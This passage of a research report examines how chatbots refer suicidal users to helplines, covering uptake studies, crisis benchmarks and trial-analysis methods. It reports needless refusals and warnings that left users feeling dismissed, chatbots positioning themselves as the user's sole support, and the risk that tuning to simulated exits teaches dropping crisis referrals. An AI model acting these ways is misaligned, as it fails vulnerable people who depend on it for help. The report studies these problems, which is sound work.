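Both trials asked people for their reasons. Koko users could choose several, while the Dutch participants chose one. The table shows answers from Koko users who were not "very likely" to use a service and from everyone who finished the Dutch trial.

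| Koko users | Share | Dutch participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53.1% | My problems aren't serious enough | 27.1% |
| I don't want the police called | 42.5% | The helpline can't help me | 20.6% |
| My thoughts are too intense | 30.7% | I'm scared to talk about my feelings | 18.9% |
| I don't trust professionals | 19.7% | I would rather solve it myself | 12.3% |
| I don't have a phone | 13.7% | I'm scared that people will find out | 11.0% |
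| | | Other reasons | 10.1% |

The lists differ partly because the researchers offered different options. In an earlier survey of Koko users, one of the most common reasons users gave was that they were not really in danger and could cope alone. Jaroszewski and colleagues left this reason off their list because they could not know whether a given user was wrong about it, and contradicting someone who was right might have felt dismissive. The most common reason in the Dutch trial was similar, yet participants there scored an average of about 33 out of 50 on a scale where 21 indicates severe suicidal thoughts.

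Some of these reasons rest on false beliefs that a chatbot could correct, for example by explaining that a line is anonymous or that callers do not have to be about to die. But "I just want to chat" is a preference. More than half of the reluctant Koko users wanted a conversation, which is what they had come to the app for, and they may not have seen a telephone number as a way to have one. A text service may suit them better. In both Koko groups, people who named the service they had used named Crisis Text Line about three times as often as a suicide hotline.

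Other people doubt that any conversation would help. Before the Dutch trial, 1,083 test-takers at high risk explained in their own words why they would not contact the helpline. The most common reason, given 259 times, was that talking to a counsellor would not work. Some wrote that they had already had professional help and it had failed. A two-sentence reassurance is unlikely to persuade them. MDedge reported similar doubts, along with embarrassment, in a 2023 survey of 118 young adults in Oregon who had suicidal thoughts.

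People who do not call a crisis line may find help elsewhere. De Beaumont's *How do Americans seek help in mental health crises* describes a 2025 study in which most American adults who had experienced a crisis in the previous year had sought help, but few had used 988 or a mobile crisis team. Those who sought help mostly turned to doctors and therapists they already knew, or to friends and community groups. An evaluator who asked redirected users only whether they had called the hotline could easily mistake people who found help elsewhere for people who had given up.

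### Do crisis lines help the people who call?

Persuading more people to call is worthwhile only if the call helps them. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of services that suicidal adults can use without a formal referral or a long wait. Nine covered telephone lines and seven covered text-based services.

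Nearly all of these studies found that people were less distressed or less suicidal afterwards. In a study of 647 calls to an American line for veterans, independent raters judged that distress, suicidal thoughts and the urgency of the danger had all fallen between the beginning and end of the calls. Taiwan's national hotline recorded similar improvements among 63,696 callers. The exception was a moderated online forum where suicidal people wrote to one another. Of 106 users who answered a survey, 35% felt better after visiting it, 53% felt the same and 12% felt worse.

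Most of this research compares the same callers before and after a call, without a control group. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have been calmer an hour later anyway. Researchers cannot ethically leave suicidal callers unanswered to measure this, but they can compare different kinds of calls. In a study of 1,507 calls, callers improved more when the counsellor had taken a course in suicide intervention, which suggests that the conversation itself has an effect. Spahn and colleagues conclude that the evidence mainly supports short-term benefits, and they ask for more randomised trials.

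The callers in these studies had also chosen to call. Someone who calls because a chatbot kept repeating the number may be less ready to talk, but someone who would never have thought of calling could gain more than a typical caller. The research doesn't show which is more common, though it gives good reason to think that crisis lines help many of the people who reach them.

Referrals made by people often fail too. In a study of 376 callers to the American lifeline, 44% of those it referred to mental health care went on to use it. The obstacles included cost and attitudes to treatment. Trained counsellors' referrals succeeded less than half the time, even with people who had asked for help, so it would be unreasonable to expect a chatbot's referral to succeed every time.

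### After a chatbot suggests a helpline

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. Two thirds had used ChatGPT. Each wrote about their most memorable experience, including what they did afterwards.

None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had consistently suggested it. One wrote that they "kept getting frustrated" by this advice, and went to sleep. If the survey had asked only about helplines, all 53 would have counted as failures. But 60% took some step that the researchers regarded as positive: 22% did a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers took as a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

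Their reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain why the helpline did not appeal to them. A third feared that another person would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden. People who chose a chatbot to avoid talking to a person may not welcome advice to ring a stranger. About a third had no access to a professional or a friend at the time, but a crisis line could have given them someone to talk to, so lack of access was only part of the problem. More than half had never tried a helpline.

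Ajmani and colleagues conclude that referrals from chatbots do not lead users to helplines, which is too strong a claim for a sample of 53 people. If all 53 had received a referral, finding that none went on to a helpline would still be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. If only 20 had, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Either rate would mean a great many calls at ChatGPT's scale.

How the researchers recruited respondents matters even more, because they used the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and so reached people who were still interested in mental health support. Someone who had given up on all help after a bad reply from a chatbot would have been unlikely to see the invitation or spend 45 minutes on the survey. Of the respondents, 79% were satisfied with their conversation with the chatbot, and only four had been actively suicidal at the time. The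 survey may also have missed people who had called a helpline and found it useful, because they might remember the counsellor's help and not think of the experience as involving AI.

The 60% figure is not a success rate for chatbots, because the study had no comparison group and some of these people would have called a friend or a therapist anyway. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot.

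Automatic referrals seem to have low uptake on other platforms as well. Ajmani and colleagues, citing research by Cheng and Yom-Tov, describe search engines' helpline notices as largely ineffective at getting people to call. They also cite *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) for low uptake when a platform shows a hotline without context. Cohen and colleagues ran a randomised test on social media of a single-session intervention, a short programme completed in one go. They noted that many platforms automatically show hotlines to young people who search for or post about suicide, and that few researchers had checked whether those young people use them.

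Ajmani and colleagues want chatbots to prepare people for human help instead of only naming a service. The chatbot might ask whom the user could talk to tomorrow, then help them work out what to say. This is plausible, and it would suit people who just want to chat. But nobody has shown that it works better than giving a hotline number, and it would keep suicidal people talking to a chatbot for longer. The researchers say it may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately.

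### Anger and second thoughts

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied more closely how people react when a chatbot turns them away. They use "refusal" for any reply that fails to engage with a request as the user expected, so some of their cases are redirections, which this report does not count as refusals. They surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had met a refusal. They then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users.

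One man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend became angry and sad when it would not continue a conversation, and felt he was losing that friend. He later decided it had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He also acknowledged that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

One of the other users, a woman with a disability, felt ashamed the first time a chatbot told her that a subject was off limits. She was reluctant to call 988 because she worried about her privacy and about police coming for a welfare check. Another user switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which was less helpful than she wanted but gave her some guidance. A third understood that the response was meant to be safe, but was left feeling that nobody could help.

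The fifth had only mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt patronised and began to wonder how the company would use what he had told it. His case is a false positive, or close to one, and it shows how a needless warning can make a person more guarded about what they say next.

If surveyed that night, the man who changed his mind would have said that the reply had hurt him. Some time later, he would have said that it had helped. Both answers would have been true. An evaluator would need to ask at both times, because the early distress matters if it puts someone in danger and the later approval matters if the reply led them to care.

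The survey also suggests that people expect the initial harm to fade. Participants read accounts of refusals and rated their effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. The average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. Overall, users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07.

Refusals may have a substantial effect despite these near-neutral ratings. Participants were judging other people's experiences, mostly negative ones that the researchers had taken from news reports and Reddit. A more balanced selection might have received higher ratings. But someone who reads about a refusal while calm may also underestimate how bad it felt at the time. The ratings also varied widely. Many participants thought a refusal was harmful and many thought it was helpful, so the average fell near the middle.

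The sample is also skewed in two opposite ways, and nobody knows which bias is larger. People with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer for a study of refusals, which would make refusals seem more harmful than they are. But the study recruited people who used chatbots for support, so it would tend to miss anyone who had stopped because of a refusal.

The professionals generally preferred a referral to letting a chatbot handle a crisis alone, because they did not trust it to respond safely. But one said that a reply containing only a crisis number could feel like the AI hanging up. Another said that after she called the police to protect clients, some told her they would never tell her anything again. A therapist can try to repair the client's trust at the next appointment, but a chatbot may not get that chance if the user has left, and may not detect the damage if the user stays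 but says less.

One professional suggested asking users which of two services they would rather try. Having a choice would give them some control, and their answer would show whether they were considering either service. A developer could easily test the approach by randomly offering some users one service and others a choice of two.

### What complaints can show

Many accounts of harm from crisis messages come from posts on public forums, such as the RedNote post that Ni and Yang discuss. Tang and colleagues found that people who wrote online about refusals mostly described bad experiences, and they point out that satisfied users often leave no record. Someone who called the number they were given and felt better has little reason to post about the chatbot.

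We can learn almost nothing about how many people feel abandoned by a crisis message from the number of complaints. Suppose 200 people post about feeling this way. If one in ten of those who feel it posts, there are 2,000 of them, but if one in 10,000 does, there are two million. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably changes whenever the subject is in the news. Forums also miss the worst cases, because people who have died or withdrawn from everyone don't post.

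Complaints are more useful as evidence of how a redirection could go wrong. Researchers can take a reason that appears in a few posts or interviews and ask a larger group about it. For example, one of the six users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed mentioned the fear that a crisis line will send the police. Six interviews reveal little about how common that fear is, but 42.5% of the reluctant Koko users chose it from the menu, or about a third of all those who had to say how likely they were to use a service. The fear was therefore common, at least among the mostly young people who used the app in 2017. There is no comparable figure for the feeling of abandonment that Ni and Yang describe, because neither the Koko menu nor the Dutch list included it.

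### What companies have published

Chatbot companies could answer some of these questions from their own records. OpenAI was exploring one-click access to help in 2025 and has since introduced it. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, users in distress can now see and contact helplines for their own country. OpenAI developed this with ThroughLine, a company that connects online platforms with crisis services. ThroughLine advertises its tools to platforms by promising "visibility into every concern, risk assessed and action taken", which suggests that at least some operators can see what users do after a referral.

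Searches found no figures from 2025 or 2026, from either companies or helplines, on how many people click, call or leave after a chatbot referral. According to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies responsible uses of AI, most prominent AI companies already use measures that range from hotline referrals to calming exercises. Because the companies have made different choices, outsiders could compare them if they had the results.

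Published figures, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, count people before they are referred. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes Trusted Contact, an optional feature that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 to connect users in crisis with someone they know, and reports that a person in crisis may struggle to set it up. It would be useful to know how many people have turned it on, and more useful to know how many of them were then reached by their contact.

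Click counts alone could mislead. The woman with the debts might read the number on her laptop and dial it on her phone, and the company would record only that she closed the session without clicking. Another user might click, wait in a queue and give up, as some people did when the Australian trial made them phone for a code. Helplines could supply some of the missing information by asking callers whether a chatbot had sent them. They would have to keep the question optional and anonymous, because Spahn and colleagues report that a request for personal information led many people to leave one Canadian suicide prevention website.

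## Why do current safety tests miss the people who leave?

Helplines can only ask callers about chatbots that the public already uses. To test a chatbot before release, developers and researchers rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests scored the same way for every chatbot. A crisis benchmark scores what the chatbot writes. The "user" is usually a message from a dataset or another language model playing a part, so no real person can leave during the test.

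### How a crisis benchmark works

In the simplest kind of safety test, a researcher sends a chatbot a message from someone in distress and scores the reply against a rubric, a written guide to good and bad answers. Clinicians can do the scoring, but when there are thousands of replies, researchers usually have a language model do it, after checking on a smaller sample that its scores agree with those of human experts.

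*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2026) tested five models on 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets, sending each message to each model three times. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that was also one of the five tested, scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Its scores were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts were that close to each other 95% of the time. The five models averaged between 4.55 and 4.94, but about 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis, which raised these averages. GPT-4o mini's own replies averaged 4.55 overall but only 3.67 on messages about suicidal thoughts.

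*Between Help and Harm* (2025), the study's preprint, gives the full scale. To score 5 on a message about suicide, a reply must be compassionate, check for immediate danger, offer crisis services that suit the user's age and location, encourage contact with professionals or trusted people, ask about a crisis plan and follow up. One suggested follow-up is "Were resources helpful?" But the test consists of one message and one reply, so the user has had no time to try the resources. A chatbot can earn credit for asking the question even if most real users would leave before answering it.

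GPT-4o mini often told people in crisis that it could not provide the help they needed. Such replies typically scored 3, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that they may discourage people from seeking help in future. The low score reflects the experts' expectations, because the test included no data on how users behaved. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) uses the same scale, so it has the same limitation.

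*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test developed at Spring Health, a mental health company. One language model plays the user, following one of 100 personas, invented profiles with an age, a history and a level of suicide risk. It talks to the chatbot being tested for up to 30 turns. A second model then reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions about it, most of them yes-or-no. The recommended test has two conversations for each persona.

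| What the rubric covers | Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge scores | One reply | A whole conversation |
| Asking about danger | Needed for a 5 | Needed for the best rating |
| Naming a crisis service | Needed for a 5 | Omitting it counts as high potential for harm |
| Reasons for not seeking help | No item | The best rating calls for addressing them |
| Warmth | Needed for a 5 | Robotic or repetitive replies lose marks |
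| Wrongly assuming a crisis | Scores 1 if the reply is distressing | Loses marks |
| Whether the user stays or leaves | No item | No item |

Several of these items cover behavior that might make a person leave, such as a robotic tone or a needless safety question. A chatbot that scores well may therefore drive fewer people away, but neither test measures whether it does.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations using an earlier version of VERA-MH. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the model judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as clinicians do. But clinicians who agree that a reply follows best practice can all be wrong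 about how a suicidal person would react to it.

### What chatbots do when the user says no

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies to test what happens after a chatbot recommends outside help (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). Each conversation opened with the user disclosing suicidal thoughts, from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intent to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still recommended help, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

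All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. A test of first replies alone would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. The researchers then measured persistence, the number of times the user could decline with the chatbot still recommending outside help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations, while 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth.

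Persistence depended much more on the chatbot than on how much danger the user was in. Users who stated an intent to act could decline 1.26 more times, on average, than those with a passive wish to be dead. The researchers also compared five chatbots with their immediate predecessors, and each newer version persisted less. Persistence fell most, by about half, in two OpenAI lines.

A chatbot with low persistence had not necessarily abandoned the user. The table compares three chatbots. Its figures are shares of the replies that followed a "no", except in the first and last rows.

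| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average persistence (0–10) | 9.94 | 8.17 | 0.01 |
| Urged outside help | 99.9% | 94.5% | 2.6% |
| Asked about the user's safety | 2.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Offered to keep talking | 0.7% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| Asked what stood in the way of getting help | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | 99.3% | 89.3% | 76.0% |

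Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 immediately stopped recommending help but kept asking about safety, and in three quarters of its conversations it recommended help again after the user changed the subject. It is unclear which model a suicidal person would find easier to keep talking to, or which would do more to keep them alive.

Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues find this worrying because suicide-prevention courses teach laypeople to connect the person with help rather than act as the source of help themselves. It is uncertain how often this happened, because the model that coded the replies flagged the behaviour in 35% of a shared sample, while three other models flagged it in between 15% and 28%.

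Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The barrier-reduction intervention that Koko tested centres on this question. The 2.0% excludes replies that guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, such as by mentioning that a service was free and confidential. It is unclear how much users would benefit if replies asked the question more often, because the Koko trial found a benefit and the Dutch helpline trial did not.

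The scripted user never leaves. Suppose one in five real users left each time a chatbot repeated a referral they had already declined. After ten repeats, only about 107 of every 1,000 would remain. The most persistent chatbot would have earned its score in conversations that most real users would have left. The scripted user also never agrees to call anyone, although persuading people to call is the main reason to persist. The study therefore cannot show whether persistence gets people to help or drives them away.

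Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether persistence helps. Many Koko users who had said they were not likely to use a crisis service later reported using one, so a first "no" is often not final. In the Dutch trial, slightly more people left when the website answered their objections. Nepal and colleagues accept that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. The decline in newer versions could therefore be a loss of safety or an improvement, though the researchers rightly warn against assuming that a new version is safer than the one it replaces.

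The researchers reached the chatbots through a programming interface, without the instructions and safety layers that companies often add, so the chatbots may also behave differently in the apps people use. The script has no equivalent of the woman with the debts, who left after one reply. All 17 chatbots would almost certainly have given her a number, and they differed only after that point.

### Testing on real conversations

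Real users can leave, so a test on their conversations could in principle count those who do. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 sessions with Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot.

The sample contained 10,000 randomly chosen sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model read each session four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's own safety software had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80 sessions and failed to do so in three.

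The researchers report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But the 800 include 264 sessions in which clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the safety software had missed, the rate was 3.75%. Clinicians also read 600 random sessions without knowing how the software had classified them. They found six cases, and Ash had given resources in all six. With so few cases, though, the true rate of giving resources could be as low as 54%.

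These figures all measure whether Ash gave users crisis resources, and the three failures show how much that can differ from whether it helped them. In one, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, but it gave no resources. The user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. In another, Ash had the user promise to contact someone but did not name a hotline. The third involved an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session. The first user may have been wrong about feeling better, and counting all three as failures was the cautious choice. But if another user had received the hotline number, felt dismissed and deleted the app, the study would have counted that session as a success.

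Sampling sessions also misses people who have left. Someone who quit in September because of a crisis message could not appear in the December sample. The judge flagged 258 sessions in September and 224 in December by the same standard, a drop that could be due to chance. Even a much larger drop would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that users were recovering, hiding their thoughts or leaving.

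Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called the Ash results reassuring. But in *Chatbot Safety* he also pointed out that showing a crisis line has become the standard for a "safe response", although there is little evidence that it works.

### Scores that come only from those who stayed

AI companies also publish the share of replies that meet their own standards. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a test of up to 40 turns that OpenAI reported in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version's share held steadier. In December 2025, Anthropic reported an overall rate of appropriate replies in multi-turn tests. These figures are useful because safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but a score for the fortieth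 turn describes only conversations that last that long.

If a company calculated such scores from its users' conversations, the scores could rise simply because the most distressed users had left. The remaining messages would be calmer, and calmer messages are easier to answer well.

Satisfaction ratings also miss the people who leave. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 suicidal users. Half of the first chatbot's users leave before it asks for a rating, and 450 of the 500 who stay (90%) are satisfied. Only 100 leave the second before rating it, and 675 of the 900 who stay (75%) are satisfied. If 30% of the people who left each chatbot would have called themselves satisfied, then satisfaction among all users is 60% for the first and 70.5% for the second. A company that compared only the ratings it collected would choose the first chatbot, even though it satisfied fewer users.

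Some researchers avoid the problem of departures by writing the user's messages in advance. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, did this for 2,160 scenarios about suicide, psychosis and other conditions. The messages followed clinical models of how each condition gets worse. Every chatbot faced the same escalation, which made the comparison fair, but the user got worse and kept writing no matter what the chatbot said. The judge also scored each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so a chatbot that gave the same hotline number six times could have received credit each time.

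### What a count of referrals shows

California's new requirement to report referral notifications has a related problem, because the total depends on how long people stay. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help about 11 times before the change of subject, while Claude Opus 5.5 usually recommended it once. If two companion chatbots differed this much and each recommendation counted as a notification, one operator could report about 11 times as many notifications as the other for the same number of people in crisis.

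A user who leaves after the first referral adds one to the operator's referral count, while one who stays and keeps getting worse may add ten more. An operator whose crisis messages drove people away could therefore report fewer referrals than one whose users stayed, and might appear to have fewer users in danger.

The referral count still has some use. A large operator that reported no referrals would almost certainly have a broken detector, and a sudden drop after a software update would be worth investigating. Reporting the number of separate users who received a referral would make the figures easier to compare.

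### Simulated users that can quit

A test could catch some departures if its simulated users could leave, as they can in VERA-MH. Those users were at first unrealistically polite and thanked the chatbot profusely, so Belli and colleagues told them to end the conversation if they felt they would get no more good information. Many then did so, apparently in frustration.

The rubric doesn't count these exits, but the published message counts allow a rough estimate of how common they were. Depending on the chatbot, simulated users sent between 98 and 144 more messages than they received. If users always wrote first, roughly that many conversations probably ended on a user's message. That would be between about half and three quarters of the conversations if each chatbot had the recommended 200. This estimate is inferred only from totals, and missing chatbot replies could also have contributed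 to the gap.

Even an exact exit rate would mean little, because it depends on how the researchers instructed the simulated users. Fewer would have left if told to be patient. People leave conversations about suicide out of frustration, but also because they feel ashamed, fear that the police will come, or decide to call a friend.

Language models tend to be poor at playing people who lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated parents with real ones in sales conversations. The simulator imitated eventual buyers almost perfectly but portrayed non-buyers as interested customers. Where a real parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulators were too cooperative and didn't show realistic frustration.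 In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of chatbots that assess medical symptoms, simulated patients could stop early but did so mainly when satisfied. A crisis test with simulated users like these would make almost any chatbot appear good at keeping people.

A useful simulated user would need several possible responses to a redirection, such as agreeing to call, dropping the subject, closing the session, switching to another chatbot, or staying and hiding its suicidal thoughts. Its willingness to continue would have to depend on what the chatbot had just written. Researchers could also have the model keep a private record of the persona's feelings, to check whether a persona that claimed to feel better had only stopped confiding.

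Developers would then need to calibrate the simulator, which means adjusting it until its exits match those of real people. The relevant quantity is the leaving rate at each turn:

leaving rate = users who leave at that turn ÷ users still present at that turn

Suppose a chatbot redirects 1,000 real users, and 240 of them (24%) leave before sending another message. Of the 760 who continue, 76 (10%) leave at the next turn. A simulator that lost 158 users at each turn would reach the same total of 316 but miss the sudden loss just after the redirection.

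Matching these rates is not enough, because people also leave for reasons unrelated to the response, such as their bus arriving. The developer would need to give a different response to a second, randomly chosen group of real users. If 15% of that group left at the first turn, the simulator should reproduce both groups' rates and the gap of nine percentage points between them. A stricter check would have the simulator predict the effect of a new response before any real user has seen it.

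Researchers have begun to work on parts of this:

- *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes an earlier project, ChatBench, that trained a model to imitate how users solving problems with a chatbot write and when they stop.
- *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tests whether a simulator can predict the turn at which the original user gave up. It leaves out conversations that ended for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A crisis simulator would have to include them, or it would blame the chatbot's reply for every departure.
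- *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) had nine people read conversations while playing the part of the user, to check whether the simulator stopped where a person would.

None of these projects compared simulated exits with those of real people in a suicidal crisis. Recruiting volunteers to play the part would be easier than obtaining private conversations, but a calm volunteer may continue a conversation that someone in crisis would leave. In the validation of VERA-MH, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at an average of 2.89 out of 5. Their ratings of how openly each user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. The second result matters more here because people who say little are among the users most likely to leave a chatbot undetected.

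Even a well-calibrated simulator could predict only who leaves, because the company records used to train it would rarely show where people went afterwards.

### The case for testing transcripts

Transcript tests are cheap and put nobody in danger. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that running VERA-MH on one chatbot costs about $220, so a developer can repeat it for every new version before release. A trial with suicidal users would take months and need careful supervision, and the company might replace the chatbot before the results came out.

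The scoring is also consistent. When each model judged the same VERA-MH conversations five times, its agreement with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98. The judges are less reliable at catching every serious failure. They identified 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, so a clean result does not prove safety.

Most importantly, these tests find dangerous replies. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that 17.5% of replies by xAI's Grok 4 Fast to messages about self-harm were harmful, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano never exceeded 1.2% in any category. In *SIM-UT*, chatbots withdrew correct emergency advice after a simulated patient played down a symptom without adding new information. Such failures need fixing regardless of how many users leave. Morrin argues that transcripts alone are not enough but still considers these tests essential for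 acute hazards.

He objects to treating an abrupt end to a conversation as harmless. Two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, so he wants researchers to measure what happens to users afterward, including whether they engaged with support. He also lists disengagement among the possible harms of safety interventions that interrupt too often or seem rigid.

Developers could improve transcript tests without waiting for such studies. VERA-MH could report how often simulated users ended the conversation and what the chatbot had written just before. Until someone has calibrated those exits against real users' behavior, developers should use them to find replies worth testing on real people, not train chatbots to reduce them. A chatbot trained that way might learn to keep simulated users by no longer mentioning the crisis line.

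## How can an evaluation estimate what happened to people who left?

To learn how real users fare after they leave, a company could run the trial outlined earlier, which compares a quick redirection with a longer supportive conversation. Before the researchers look for users who left, they have to decide how leaving should affect the comparison, because either response can look better on the same data depending on that decision.

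### Choosing the question

Drug trials have the same problem when patients stop taking their tablets. ICH, an international council through which regulators and drug companies agree on standards, set out a common approach in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019), which the FDA has also issued as non-binding guidance. Under this approach, researchers should define their estimand, an exact statement of the effect they want to measure, before they design the trial. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental health researchers, lists what an estimand has to specify: the treatments, the people, the outcome, how the outcome is summarised for each group, and how "intercurrent events" are handled.

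An intercurrent event, such as switching to another drug or dying, happens after treatment begins and affects what later measurements mean or whether they can exist. ICH distinguishes these events from missing data, much as non-use differs from dropout. In a chatbot trial, closing the chat after a redirection is an intercurrent event, while ignoring the follow-up survey creates missing data.

Suppose the trial assigns 1,000 people to each group, and a week later the researchers reach all 2,000 and ask whether they are in touch with any source of help. In the redirection group, 300 people had left the session within ten minutes. Of these, 150 are in touch with help, as are 350 of the 700 who stayed. In the supportive group, 220 people had left, and 60 of them are in touch with help, as are 390 of the 780 who stayed.

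| How the analysis treats leaving | What it asks | Redirection | Supportive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it ("treatment policy") | How many people had help a week later, whether or not they left? | 50% | 45% |
| Counts it as a bad outcome ("composite") | How many people stayed and had help a week later? | 35% | 39% |
| Sets it aside ("hypothetical") | How many would have had help if nobody had left? | 50% | 50% |

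Redirection is five points better by the first method, four points worse by the second and no different by the third. All three calculations are correct. The hypothetical figures depend on the guess that the people who left would have done as well as the others if they had stayed.

ICH describes two further strategies. "While on treatment" uses only what happened before the person left, which is roughly what a transcript test does. ICH warns that a treatment can shorten this period by causing people to stop. "Principal stratum" covers only a certain group of people, such as those who would have stayed whichever reply they received. Researchers cannot identify this group just by comparing the people who stayed under each reply. In the example, at least 80 of the 780 people who stayed for the supportive conversation would probably have left after a redirection.

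The treatment policy strategy is usually the best main analysis for a developer choosing between two replies, because people will also leave in ordinary use. *The estimands framework* supports using the strategy to evaluate routine practice only if the event, here leaving, would also occur there. ICH suggests reporting how often the event occurred in each group alongside the main result, which here would be the 300 and 220 departures. Counting every departure as a bad outcome would penalise a reply for sending people to a friend or a hotline.

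The hypothetical strategy could hide the harm under investigation. If a reply humiliated someone and he left because of it, estimating how he would have fared had he stayed leaves the humiliation out of the calculation. ICH is similarly doubtful about assuming that patients who stopped a drug because of side effects had kept taking it. The strategy makes more sense for users cut off by a message limit, if the company plans to abolish the limit. Researchers can handle different events differently within one trial, and they must treat deaths separately because they cannot measure distress after someone has died. *Tools to help patients and other stakeholders’ input* describes ways to involve patients in these choices. People who have confided in a chatbot during a crisis may have strong views on whether leaving it was a failure.

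The Dutch helpline trial's published comparison, 33.1% against 35.7%, covers only people who finished. Of everyone assigned, 20.0% of the tailored-message group and 23.5% of the control group finished and clicked through to the helpline, a slightly larger difference that could still be due to chance. As *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* explains, whether data are missing can depend on the strategy. Someone who closed the page before reaching the buttons did not click, so a count of clicks has no missing data. But if the aim is to count how many people contacted the helpline by any route, the data are missing for nearly everyone.

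### What imputation can and cannot repair

Researchers often impute missing outcomes, which means estimating them from similar people who did answer. This works if the data are "missing at random", meaning that among people who look alike in the researchers' records, those who answered have the same outcomes on average as those who didn't. Some kinds of people can still answer less often than others.

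Suppose a group contains 500 people at high risk and 500 at lower risk. Only 200 of the high-risk people answer the survey, and 80 of them (40%) have called a crisis line. Of the lower-risk people, 400 answer and 80 (20%) have called. The rate among everyone who answered is 26.7%, which gives the high-risk people too little weight. If we impute the missing answers by assuming that 40% of the missing high-risk people and 20% of the missing lower-risk people also called, the overall rate is 30%. This is the right estimate if the data are missing at random.

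But people may have ignored the survey because they had not called and were embarrassed to admit it. The data are then missing not at random, since whether a person answers depends on what their answer would be. If none of the 400 missing people called, the true rate is 16%. The researchers would have the same 600 answers in either case, so they could not determine which rate was right by analyzing those answers.

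Jaroszewski and colleagues checked whether people's risk level, type of crisis or assigned version of the app predicted who answered the Koko survey. They found no statistically significant relationship and took this as a sign that the data were missing completely at random, meaning non-response was unrelated to anything. They then imputed the missing answers 1,000 times and got nearly the same result. These checks are worth doing, but they can detect only differences in data the app recorded before the survey. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a review of how registries handle missing questionnaires, includes a simulated example in which adjusting for non-response barely changed the estimate. It cautions that such agreement is not formal evidence that data are missing at random.

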